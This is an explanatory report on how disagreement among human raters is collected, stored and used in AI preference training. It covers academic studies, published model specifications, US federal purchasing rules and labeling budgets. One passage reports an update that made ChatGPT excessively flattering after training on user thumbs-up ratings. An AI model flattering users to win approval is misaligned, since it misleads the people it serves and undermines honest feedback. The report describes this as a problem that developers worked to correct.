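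Choosing a single winner in preference data can be arbitrary, as the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues shows. On 44 of 107 prompts, at least two responses tied for the most acceptances. On 23 prompts, more than one response was acceptable to all three people who judged it. A benchmark that counted only one of those responses as correct would penalize a reward model for choosing another that everyone had accepted.

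Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt distorted the result. Response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, even though B had the most total acceptances (220, compared with 212 for A and 193 for C). They interpret this as majority voting hiding support for B and C, but tie-breaking may explain most of it. If people accepted each response independently at its observed rate and every tie went to the response listed first, A would win about 58 prompts, B about 35 and C about 14.

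The pattern is therefore weak evidence that voting suppresses particular cultural views. It is better evidence of a practical problem with benchmarks, which is that a rule nobody thinks about can determine which of several good responses counts as correct.

### Raters whom perspectivist models predict poorly

Even a model trained to predict individual raters might serve some of them badly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted held-back ratings in 46 English datasets. People had rated the texts in these datasets for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment.

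For each rater, they calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating. They then checked whether this disagreement score predicted the algorithm's error. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range.

Error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 1 to 5, whose squared range is 16, that adds 0.4 to the squared error. If an algorithm were typically off by one point for an average rater, it would be off by about 1.2 points ($\sqrt{1.4}$) for a rater one standard deviation more unusual. Leaving out any one family of algorithms did not change the result, so it doesn't come only from the simple baselines that predict an average.

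More surprisingly, the algorithms were not significantly worse for people who had given fewer ratings. This result doesn't support buying more labels from unusual raters as a way to serve them better, but it doesn't rule that out either, because nobody tested the effect of adding or removing ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Gordon and colleagues and by Eckman and colleagues, in which giving more weight to underrepresented groups may have corrected biased predictions.

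Careless raters probably account for some of the error, since no algorithm can predict a random click. The researchers relied on each dataset's creators to screen them out, so their results can't distinguish a consistent minority view from noise.

The study also measures error, not improvement over a model that ignores individual differences. Suppose such a model has a squared error of 1 for typical raters and 4 for dissenters, and a perspectivist model reduces these to 0.9 and 2.5. The perspectivist model would still be least accurate for dissenters, but it would have reduced their error the most. It could instead help dissenters least if the algorithms mostly pull predictions towards the average. The published results fit either possibility.

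The researchers suggest that dataset creators who want high model performance use guidelines that increase agreement. This is sensible if raters disagree because they are confused about the task. But if they disagree because they hold different values, stricter guidelines would improve the score by asking them to stop expressing the opinions that the algorithm predicted poorly. The result would be the kind of filtered data that perspectivist labelling was meant to replace.

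### Evidence on measures that product teams use

There is little public evidence that keeping disagreement improves a commercial product. None of the studies above measured whether users were more satisfied or more likely to keep using a chatbot. The clearest gains are in detecting contested comparisons and choosing a model judge. A product team might care about both, but neither shows that users got better responses.

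The evidence on calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, is slightly better. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work, and the HateXplain model with a separate output for each rater was less confident in its errors at the boundary. This could matter for a safety filter that sends uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident filter would send too few. Neither result comes from a deployed filter.

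A larger benefit is most plausible in safety. *Diverging Preferences* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to refuse whenever any user would consider compliance unsafe. A majority label doesn't work for that policy because it hides the minority objection that should trigger a refusal. Chua and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ali and colleagues in which how developers handled disagreement could change a trained model's behavior. Its title refers to trade-offs between safety and inclusivity, so improving one could worsen the other.

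## Pressure on developers to train one consistent behaviour

A developer that can measure disagreement still has to decide what its model will do. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. If raters judge whether a response follows such a document, instead of whether they like the response, a label that disagrees with the others looks like a mistake.

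### Rating by opinion and rating by rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking for labels. Descriptive labeling asks raters for their own beliefs, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive labeling asks raters to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, so developers can use the labels to train a model to apply that belief consistently. Neither is better in general. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a social media company's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

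In descriptive labeling, a disagreement may be a real difference in belief or an error, and the labels alone don't show which. In prescriptive labeling, Röttger and colleagues call disagreement "a call to action", because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. The developer corrects the label or rewrites the guideline, and either fix is supposed to remove the disagreement. Agreement cutoffs and discussions that end in one label therefore make sense for a client with a rule to enforce.

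To illustrate the contrast, the researchers split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
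| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The 73.9 percent agreement is only about 7 percentage points above chance. A kappa of 0.20 implies that the raters would have agreed about 67 percent of the time by chance, since $(0.739 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) \approx 0.67$.

The group given the short definition is the most relevant to RLHF. Its members were asked to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than the people asked for their personal feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The raters with the short definition probably relied on their own views. A developer that tells raters only to choose the "more helpful" response is likely to get opinions too, even if it treats the labels as applications of a standard. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because the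 data neither represents the range of opinion nor encodes one policy.

The experiment covers one task with two possible labels. It shows that detailed guidelines can make people agree, but twenty people could agree just as well on how to apply a bad guideline.

### One request under both instructions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a useful example for comparing the two methods. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. One response mentions the industry's heavy regulation and then provides a structured plan. The other begins with ethical questions that the user should address first. The first response complies with the Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification. The second violates it by emphasising that the user needs to justify the business.

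Suppose a developer asks 100 raters which response they prefer, and 60 choose the plan while 40 choose the ethical questions. Some of the 40 may have lost a relative to smoking, and others may think a good adviser would raise the issue. None of them has made a mistake, and the developer has learned that the request divides people. Each rater's labels on similar prompts could show whether the same people also want moral caution about gambling or alcohol.

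The developer then gives the same people a rule not to demand an ethical justification for a legal business, and 97 choose the plan. The other three presumably overlooked the rule or misread a response. Nobody has changed their mind about tobacco, but under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap the reward model learns between the two scores grows from $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ with people's own opinions to $\ln(97/3) = 3.48$ with the rule, more than eight times as large.

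A third response might provide the whole plan and add a paragraph on the health effects of smoking. Raters could easily disagree about whether that paragraph breaks the rule, and the developer would then need to clarify the rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they used. If they did, the developer might find that half had applied the rule about justification and half a rule about giving complete information. It could then decide which rule takes priority, instead of telling everyone to be more careful.

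### What the published specifications contain

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it drew partly on documentation the company already used. OpenAI now separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Developers here are the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models.

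OpenAI's standard for a good rule comes close to requiring high inter-rater agreement. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as "clearly inside or outside the lines", although OpenAI allows for judgment calls at the margins. OpenAI also treats an ambiguity as a reason to update the Spec if different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. Röttger and colleagues recommend the same response to disagreement in prescriptive projects.

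Contested topics are harder to reduce to a rule. One line of the Spec reads, "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that people could interpret this line in many ways and so rank responses differently. One rater might think the line permits a one-sided essay that denies climate change, while another might think the Spec's commitment to truthfulness rules the essay out.

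Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's constitution* (2026) is "the final authority" on the company's vision for its model, and Anthropic wants all its other guidance and training to be consistent with it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company has shifted from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, and that it uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. If a model does the ranking, as in AI feedback, there may be no group of raters whose disagreement a developer could keep.

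The claim that human raters now mostly apply rules is partly an inference. It is well documented for NVIDIA, whose guidelines ranked correctness above clarity, and for OpenAI in its 2022 instructions. For current commercial projects, the specifications show what the companies want but not what their raters read before choosing a response.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. This might give raters more room to express their tastes on length and format, which were among the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But OpenAI can still set a house style without writing it in the Spec. In May 2026, for example, it updated one of its models to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy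 responses".

### Why developers want a rule

Business customers need to know how a model will behave before they release it to the public. A bank might test a customer service assistant on 500 questions about debt. If the model responds sympathetically to one wording and bluntly to another because different raters judged similar prompts, the bank can learn little from a passing result about how the model will answer its customers. OpenAI argues that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts" and makes behaviour easier to understand.

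Rules also make tests repeatable. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. If a new model answered the tobacco request with ethical questions, a tester could record a failure under the rule. If the tester knew only that people had split 60 to 40, they couldn't say whether the new model was better or worse unless the company had decided how to handle such splits.

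When a model refuses a request, the user may want to know why. "Most of our raters preferred a refusal" gives the user little to argue with, but if there is a published rule, the user can argue that it is wrong, unclear or badly applied. OpenAI similarly argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". Röttger and colleagues also count visibility as an advantage of written guidelines, since people can review and challenge the belief set out in them.

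Training on raw preferences can also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company later said the update included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

This is a good reason not to train directly on whatever users like at the time, but it does little to justify keeping only one label per comparison. Suppose a user submits a bad business plan, and 70 of 100 raters prefer a response that praises it. Keeping only the majority label makes that preference look unanimous. A rule against flattery would reverse the label, and the 30 dissenting labels could have alerted the developer that it needed such a rule. The problem also continued after the rollback. Releasebot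 records that OpenAI updated GPT-6 for some users in October 2026 to reduce "overly flattering language".

Good rules are expensive to write and apply. Röttger and colleagues note that people who write guidelines need to know the subject, that raters may need training, and that no guideline covers every case. They cite Facebook's 300 pages of moderator guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. But once a developer has a usable rule, a language model can apply it for less than a cent per comparison.

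Someone also has to choose which belief the rule will contain. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Spec, and any employee can propose a change. Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and many others contributed. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach a consensus when they write down the tradeoffs precisely. This is plausible, though people who work for the same company may find it easier to agree than its users would. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the process.

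### What US federal buyers require

The American government has also given developers a political reason to control their models' behaviour. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's responses unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

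Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the White House's budget office. His December 2025 memo requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must provide:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data
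- resources for users
- a way to report responses that violate the principles

Agencies should make relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

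In a May 2026 letter on its own purchasing, the Department of Energy (2026) restates the two principles and agencies' duty to enforce them.

Vought's memo could affect labeling indirectly, although it doesn't mention raters, preference labels or RLHF and doesn't require developers to discard disagreement. This is because agencies may ask for more than the required minimum of information, including the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best case for a gun control law and then for the best case against it. The model should make an equally serious effort both times, but people don't have to agree on which essay is better. Raters with different politics would be useful judges of whether the effort was equal.

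Agencies can also ask about training or development outside the United States, including the type of activity and the country. Vought doesn't specify whether rating counts as either. If it does, a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, with raters in 77 countries and regions, would require more paperwork than one with raters only in the United States. The extra paperwork could discourage a developer from collecting a wider range of opinion.

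The order's use of the word "intentionally" could make it easier for an agency to object to a written rule on a divisive issue than to unexamined labels, even though the rule is easier to correct. A company that writes down a position has clearly chosen it, while one whose raters mostly share that position could train the same behaviour without anyone having decided to. This is one possible reading of the order, and a developer could avoid the problem by writing a rule that calls for balance.

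The contract terms probably increase pressure for uniformity more than the principles do. A vendor that could lose a contract over a political response has good reason to decide in advance how its model should handle such prompts. But neither principle requires every user to get the same response, and the order explicitly allows partisan responses that a user requests. Agencies can also ask vendors about customisable system instructions, which let a customer adjust a model's behaviour.

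### Whether one behaviour needs one label

A model can behave consistently even when raters disagree, because training with only a light penalty for drifting from the starting model magnifies a small majority preference. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1 and raters split 60 to 40 in favour of the plan, a model that started with even odds on the tobacco request would give the plan about 98 percent of the time.

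Finding the preferred response is cheaper when raters agree, because contested comparisons need more raters to settle by majority vote. A developer that has already chosen a policy would waste money by asking raters for their opinions in every training comparison, though it might still want those opinions while writing the policy. Similarly, a town council can learn that 40 percent of residents oppose a new speed limit and still set a single limit.

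The opinions would help more with some kinds of instruction than with others. OpenAI gives its instructions different levels of authority, and the last column of the table lists ways a developer could use disagreement at each level.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Who can change it | Possible use of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help make a bomb | Neither users nor developers | Finding cases where the rule is unclear |
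| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | A user or developer, by explicit instruction | Finding questions on which people dispute what is neutral |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | A user or developer, even without an explicit instruction | Choosing the default and deciding which settings to offer |

The case for uniform labels is strongest for hard rules. A developer whose model must never help anyone make a bomb has no reason to account for raters who would prefer detailed instructions.

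The pressure to train one consistent behaviour is weakest for tone and style. Suppose 70 of 100 users want short responses and 30 want long ones. If the default is short and half of the other 30 change a setting, 85 users get what they want. The developer can choose the default from a simple vote count, but it needs information about individual preferences to know which settings are worth building. For example, rater-level labels could show whether the people who want long responses also want a formal tone, in which case one setting might serve both preferences.

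A specification can also call for balance, and disagreement can help a developer decide where to apply it. If careful raters with different politics consistently disagree about which summary of an issue is fair, the model might need to present more than one view. The developer could train the model to include competing arguments in every response on contested issues, which is still a single policy. The disagreement can't show whether the arguments are equally sound, so the developer still has to check the facts.

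OpenAI's products already behave differently for different users. Its Spec has additional principles for users under 18. The October 2026 update made GPT-6 less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. Companies may want predictable behaviour for each user and product without wanting the same behaviour everywhere.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

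OpenAI published a study in August 2025 that tested its Spec against the opinions of about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and came originally from more than 50. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. OpenAI generated three responses to each prompt to represent different realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their rankings, scored OpenAI's criteria and added their own. This method is descriptive labelling, and the rankings contain more information than single choices.

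OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, which is prescriptive labeling without a human rater. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

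The 80 percent figure could describe two very different situations. In the first, participants split 80 to 20 on every pair of responses and the model's ranking always matches the majority, so no other single ranking could match more of the participants' choices. In the second, participants agree with one another on everything and the model gets a fifth of the pairs wrong, so OpenAI could in principle raise agreement to 100 percent by changing the Spec. Measuring agreement between participants would distinguish the two, because two people would agree 68 percent of the time in the first situation and always in the second.

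The model's rankings also depended on how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the text is underspecified, that different models can produce different results, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this model's rankings. Some apparent conflicts between the public and the Spec may therefore have been conflicts between the public and this model's interpretation.

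OpenAI tried two methods of turning the results into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they increased agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the preferences, and a model checked the changes against participants' written reasons. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI found the researcher's method more creative but harder to use with more participants.

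OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals clarified existing principles, while others would have changed them. OpenAI noted that changes were less likely at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy. Its internal review also considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. The company promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Spec.

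The study shows that a developer can collect conflicting opinions and still maintain one specification. It is weaker evidence that the minority influenced the result, because OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a limitation and accepts that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". It released the data for other researchers and suggested future work could define several defaults, each based on different values.

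## Affordable ways to collect and store disagreement

OpenAI's collective alignment study was a special project with about 1,000 participants. A developer can learn about disagreement for much less money, starting with the labels it already buys. The cheapest changes affect only what the developer stores. Others redirect part of an existing labeling budget, and the most expensive require a separate group of raters.

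### Keeping the judgments already paid for

When a vendor collects three judgments on a comparison and delivers only the winner, the client pays for three opinions and receives one. It could ask for a row for each judgment instead, with:

- codes for the comparison and the rater
- the rater's choice and how confident she was
- the times at which she opened and submitted the task
- the version of the instructions she followed
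- whether a reviewer rejected the judgment, and why

At 200 bytes a row, 100,000 judgments would take up about 20 megabytes, so storage costs almost nothing. Rating software can log judgment times automatically, and raters can state a confidence level in a few seconds.

The last item allows a vendor to mark filtered judgments instead of deleting them. In the HelpSteer2 project, Scale AI and NVIDIA excluded about half of all judgments. A developer that receives marked judgments can leave them out of training, add them back later or test whether the filter helped. The vendor also needs to record the reason, because the label "rejected" alone doesn't distinguish a rater who failed an attention check from one who disagreed with two colleagues.

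The developer has to put these requirements in the vendor's contract before work starts, since nobody can recover judgments that the vendor never saved. The contract should also require the vendor to save each rater's first answer before any discussion, identify each rater by the same code across batches and projects, and pass on follow-up questions. Vendors may object because rejected judgments show a client how much poor work came in, and because the client might use labels it had refused to pay for. A lower price for rejected judgments, or a clause that limits them to research, could settle the second objection. The limits on publication that Lambert describes in vendor contracts needn't prevent this, because a developer can keep the data without publishing it.

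NVIDIA first released its HelpSteer2 dataset with only average scores and later added the individual ones, so it must have kept them. Xu and colleagues urge others to release individual scores too. It is unclear how many developers require their vendors to keep these scores, because the contracts are seldom public.

Better records preserve disagreement that voting or filtering would otherwise erase after collection. They can't show how raters would have split on a comparison that only one person judged, and they don't give the training team a reason to use the extra labels.

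### Privacy risks of rater-level records

Replacing a rater's name with a code doesn't make her record anonymous. If she compares responses about abortion, prayer and depression, her choices may reveal her politics, religion and health even if nobody asks about them. She may also mention her town or employer when she explains a choice.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, replaced names with pseudonymous codes, checked the text for personal information and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone. They warn that privacy risks remain, especially because the conversations are sensitive. PRISM is riskier than most internal databases would be, since it is public and links each rating to a detailed profile.

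Demographic details make people much easier to identify. Suppose a dataset has 20 raters from one country and records five age bands, two genders and four religions. These categories allow 40 combinations, and many raters will have one that nobody else in the dataset shares. A developer can avoid this by storing only the rater code.

The vendor can hold the list that links codes to names, and the developer can restrict access to written explanations. The contract can also set a date for deleting the list. After that date nobody can ask the same raters again, so the developer should finish any repeat questions first.

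A complete record of how often each rater disagrees could also put jobs at risk by making it easier to drop consistent dissenters from a project. The developer could forbid the vendor from using the record this way, but would have trouble checking that the vendor complied.

### Two ways to spend 100,000 labels

A developer that wants to know how raters' opinions divide has to buy more than one label for some comparisons, but it can limit the repeat labels to a small share of its budget.

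Under Plan A, it collects one label on each of 90,000 comparisons and ten on each of another 1,000, which it picks at random. Under Plan B, it collects one label on each of $N$ comparisons and a second on a random 5 percent of them. Where the two raters differ, it buys eight more. If two raters agree 72 percent of the time, as OpenAI's summarization raters did, 28 percent of the pairs will differ, and the budget is

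$$N(1 + 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.28 \times 8) = 1.162N = 100{,}000$$

This gives an $N$ of about 86,000.

| Labels on the comparison | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90,000 comparisons | about 81,750 |
| Two | none | about 3,100 |
| Ten | 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| Total comparisons | 91,000 | about 86,000 |

Plan A covers 9 percent fewer comparisons than buying one label for each of 100,000 comparisons, and Plan B covers about 14 percent fewer. If each judgment takes 15 minutes at the generalist rate of $16 an hour, the whole budget is about $571,000, including the vendor's share. Plan A's 9,000 repeat labels account for about $51,000 of that.

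Plan B covers more contested comparisons than Plan A. Suppose five-twelfths of all comparisons split raters 70 to 30 and the rest split them 90 to 10, which produces the same 72 percent agreement. Plan A would collect ten labels on about 417 of the 70-to-30 comparisons, and Plan B on about 750.

Plan B also misses many contested comparisons. Two raters agree by chance on 58 percent of comparisons that split 70 to 30, and the developer would never return to those under Plan B. Even on a comparison that divides people equally, the first two raters agree half the time. In the example, about 1,040 of the 3,100 comparisons where both raters agreed would split 70 to 30. The developer can check for this by buying eight more labels on each of a random 100 of the 3,100. This takes 800 labels, less than 1 percent of the budget, and would find about 34 comparisons that Plan B had wrongly treated as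 settled.

A second problem with Plan B is that it makes splits look closer than they are, because every comparison that gets ten labels starts with one vote for each response. A comparison that truly splits 70 to 30 would average 66 to 34 over all ten labels. The developer should estimate the split from only the last eight.

Plan A is better for building a fair test set, because its 1,000 comparisons include easy ones in their usual proportion. Its raters can also do all the work in one round, whereas under Plan B the remaining labels can't be ordered until the second label is in. Plan B is better for collecting cases to study when writing a behaviour specification. Both plans would estimate the overall rate of disagreement to within about 1.3 percentage points.

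Either plan makes multiple opinions affordable, but only if the vendor exempts the repeated comparisons from its usual agreement checks. Otherwise the developer would pay for ten opinions and receive only those that agree. The closest documented commercial practices served other purposes. OpenAI's 2020 project sent raters a shared pool of questions to check quality, and NVIDIA bought extra judgments on disputed HelpSteer2 items to resolve them.

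### Predicting which comparisons will divide people

Plan B is to buy second labels at random, which is wasteful if software can predict where people will disagree. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested how well a model can predict this disagreement from the text alone. They used three datasets in which several people had rated each text for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on a three- or five-point scale.

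Small models were trained to predict how widely the ratings of each text would vary. Some predicted the variance directly, while others predicted the share of raters at each point on the scale, which was then used to calculate the variance. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance, which would be 1 if a model put every text in the right order, was between about 0.3 and 0.45. Models trained on the full scale did little better than a baseline trained only on the share of raters above the midpoint. On the hate speech data, for example, the best full-scale model reached 0.454 and the baseline 0.435.

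A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and actual disagreement is still useful. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, about half of the 5 percent of items with the highest predictions would be among the most divisive fifth of all items, compared with a fifth of items chosen at random. A developer could therefore improve Plan B by using the predictions to choose some of the items that get a second label and choosing the rest at random, to find divisive items that the model misses.

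The models' F1 score of about 0.92 on the toxicity data, one of the study's better results, is less informative than it looks. F1 combines the share of disagreements a model finds with the share of its predicted disagreements that are correct. Raters differed on around 85 percent of the toxicity texts, so a program that always predicted disagreement would also score about 0.92.

Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to separate texts that provoke opposite reactions from those on which ratings merely vary. They divide the scale into low, middle and high ratings and define an Opposition Index:

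$$\text{index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

Each $P$ is the share of raters in that part of the scale. In one example, three people called a tweet about Trump and fake news offensive and three called it inoffensive, so the index is 1. If all six had chosen the middle rating, the index would be 0.

The index could also be useful for preference data. Suppose five of ten raters prefer response A and five prefer B. If all ten preferences are strong, and the developer counts strong preferences as the ends of the scale, the index is 1. If all ten are slight, it is 0. The vote is 5 to 5 in both cases, but only the first case suggests that one default response would seriously disappoint half of the users.

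The models were worst at predicting the most opposed texts, for which they predicted about 0.4 when the measured index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts are rare, that a few careless ratings can make a text look polarizing, and that part of the opposition depends on who the raters are. Having few raters per text probably explains some of the gap. If people split 70 to 30 between the two ends of the scale, the true index is 0.6, but four raters will split evenly 26 percent of the time and produce an index of 1. A model that correctly predicted 0.6 would then seem to underestimate the index.

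A predictor built for one project may also fail on another. *Who and What?* analyzed four datasets of harmful language and found that the features associated with higher or lower ratings varied considerably between them. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. A model that learned this pattern could predict poorly on a project whose raters have a different mix of ages.

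None of these texts were pairs of chatbot responses. On preference data, the detectors in *Diverging Preferences* found contested comparisons better than chance but also flagged many that weren't contested. Predicting disagreement makes it cheaper to decide which items need more raters, but it doesn't replace the raters' judgments. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend assigning more raters to items likely to divide people, though they didn't test this in a live labeling project. It isn't known whether any commercial developer assigns raters this way for preference data.

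### Using the strength of a preference

A developer that buys only one label per comparison can still get more information from each label by using the strength of the preference, which standard training usually ignores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on that strength without relying on its exact value.

The method first groups comparisons in which the signal of preference strength means roughly the same thing. If the signal is response time, each rater's comparisons form a separate group, since a confident answer from a slow reader may take longer than a hesitant one from a fast reader. The method then ranks the comparisons within each group from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking, with larger score differences for stronger preferences.

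Suppose a rater clearly preferred the winner of one comparison and slightly preferred the winner of another. If the reward model scores the winners above the losers by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the probability it gives to the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a score difference of zero. It pushes both differences above zero, so the model also learns which response won. If both differences are 1.25, the probability is 0.34. If the clear preference has a difference of 2 and the slight one has 0.5, the probability rises to 0.46, so training favors a larger difference for the clear preference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can mix old labels that don't record preference strength with new ones that do.

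Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on MultiPref and measured the results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test for reward models:

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four raters | 3.0 points better than Bradley-Terry |
| Rater's stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

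With agreement as the signal, the method needed about 30 percent fewer comparisons to match the final Bradley-Terry score. This saves money only for a developer that already buys four judgments per comparison. If standard training needs 1,000 comparisons, the method needs about 700, but four judgments on each come to 2,800. A developer that had planned to buy one judgment per comparison would pay almost three times as much.

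The result still gives a training team a reason to keep repeated labels it already has. A majority vote gives a 3 to 1 split the same weight as a unanimous choice, while ResponseRank learns a smaller score difference for the split. The gain also appeared on a test with one right answer per item, where other ways of keeping disagreement have seldom improved the score.

The signals available from a single rater were much weaker. Stated preference strength may have helped too little because raters used the two levels unevenly and didn't always judge their own confidence well. MultiPref raters also had to explain and categorize their choices, which may have obscured the link between a quick answer and a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues had better results with artificial data and simulated response times, where the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Response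 times might be more useful when raters only click on a response, but the real data gives little support for that yet.

A developer should store confidence and response times because doing so costs little, but it can't yet count on them for a 30 percent saving. The study also didn't use its language reward models to train a chatbot, so it didn't test whether users would notice any improvement.

### Learning a rater's tastes from a few examples

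If each label is stored with a code for its rater, a model can learn how people's tastes differ even when no item is labeled more than once, but it normally needs a lot of data on each person.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses the problem of learning individual preferences when each user provides only a few comparisons. A separate reward model for each user would overfit, memorizing those few choices instead of learning the person's tastes, while a single shared model would miss the differences between people. The paper proposes training a shared starting point from which a model can adapt quickly to a new person.

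Low-rank reward modeling, or LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a different approach. It assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the score that user $u$ gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u$$

The vector $e(x,y)$ is a language model's numerical summary of the prompt and response. Each column of the matrix $V$ is a quality that people might value, and $w_u$ lists how much user $u$ values each one. All users share $V$ and differ only in their weights $w_u$.

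Suppose there are two qualities, brevity and formality. Response A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and response B the reverse. A rater with a weight of 2 for brevity and 0.5 for formality gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose A 82 percent of the time. A rater with these weights swapped would choose A 18 percent of the time. In practice, the model learns the qualities from the data, and they may not have such clear names.

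The saving comes from how little the model has to learn about each new rater. If $e(x,y)$ contained 4,096 numbers, a separate linear reward model would need 4,096 weights per rater, while a model with five shared qualities would need only five per rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains that once the shared qualities are fixed, a developer can fit a new rater's weights from very few comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers an unseen user's weights from a few examples, but first estimates a range of plausible weights. Estimating a range is sensible because four or five choices may fit several different tastes.

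The low cost applies only to raters added after the model has learned the shared qualities, which requires enough varied raters at the start. If almost nobody in that first group values deference to religious tradition, the model may be unable to represent a later rater who does. Perspectivist models also tend to predict unusual raters less accurately.

These methods remove the need for ten labels on the same comparison, at least in training. They still require long-term rater IDs and new training code, and the developer has to decide which user gets which response. Little public information shows whether commercial developers use them. The methods fit a product with personal settings better than one that gives everyone the same answer.

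### Collecting disagreement from a separate panel

A developer that doesn't want to change its main labeling pipeline can set up a smaller panel with its own instructions, in which raters give their own opinions and the vendor doesn't penalize them for disagreeing. The main pipeline can then keep its guidelines and agreement checks.

PRISM shows that collecting disagreement can be cheap. Kirk and colleagues recruited its 1,500 participants through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Total pay came to about £15,750, or roughly £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations, not counting Prolific's fees or the researchers' time.

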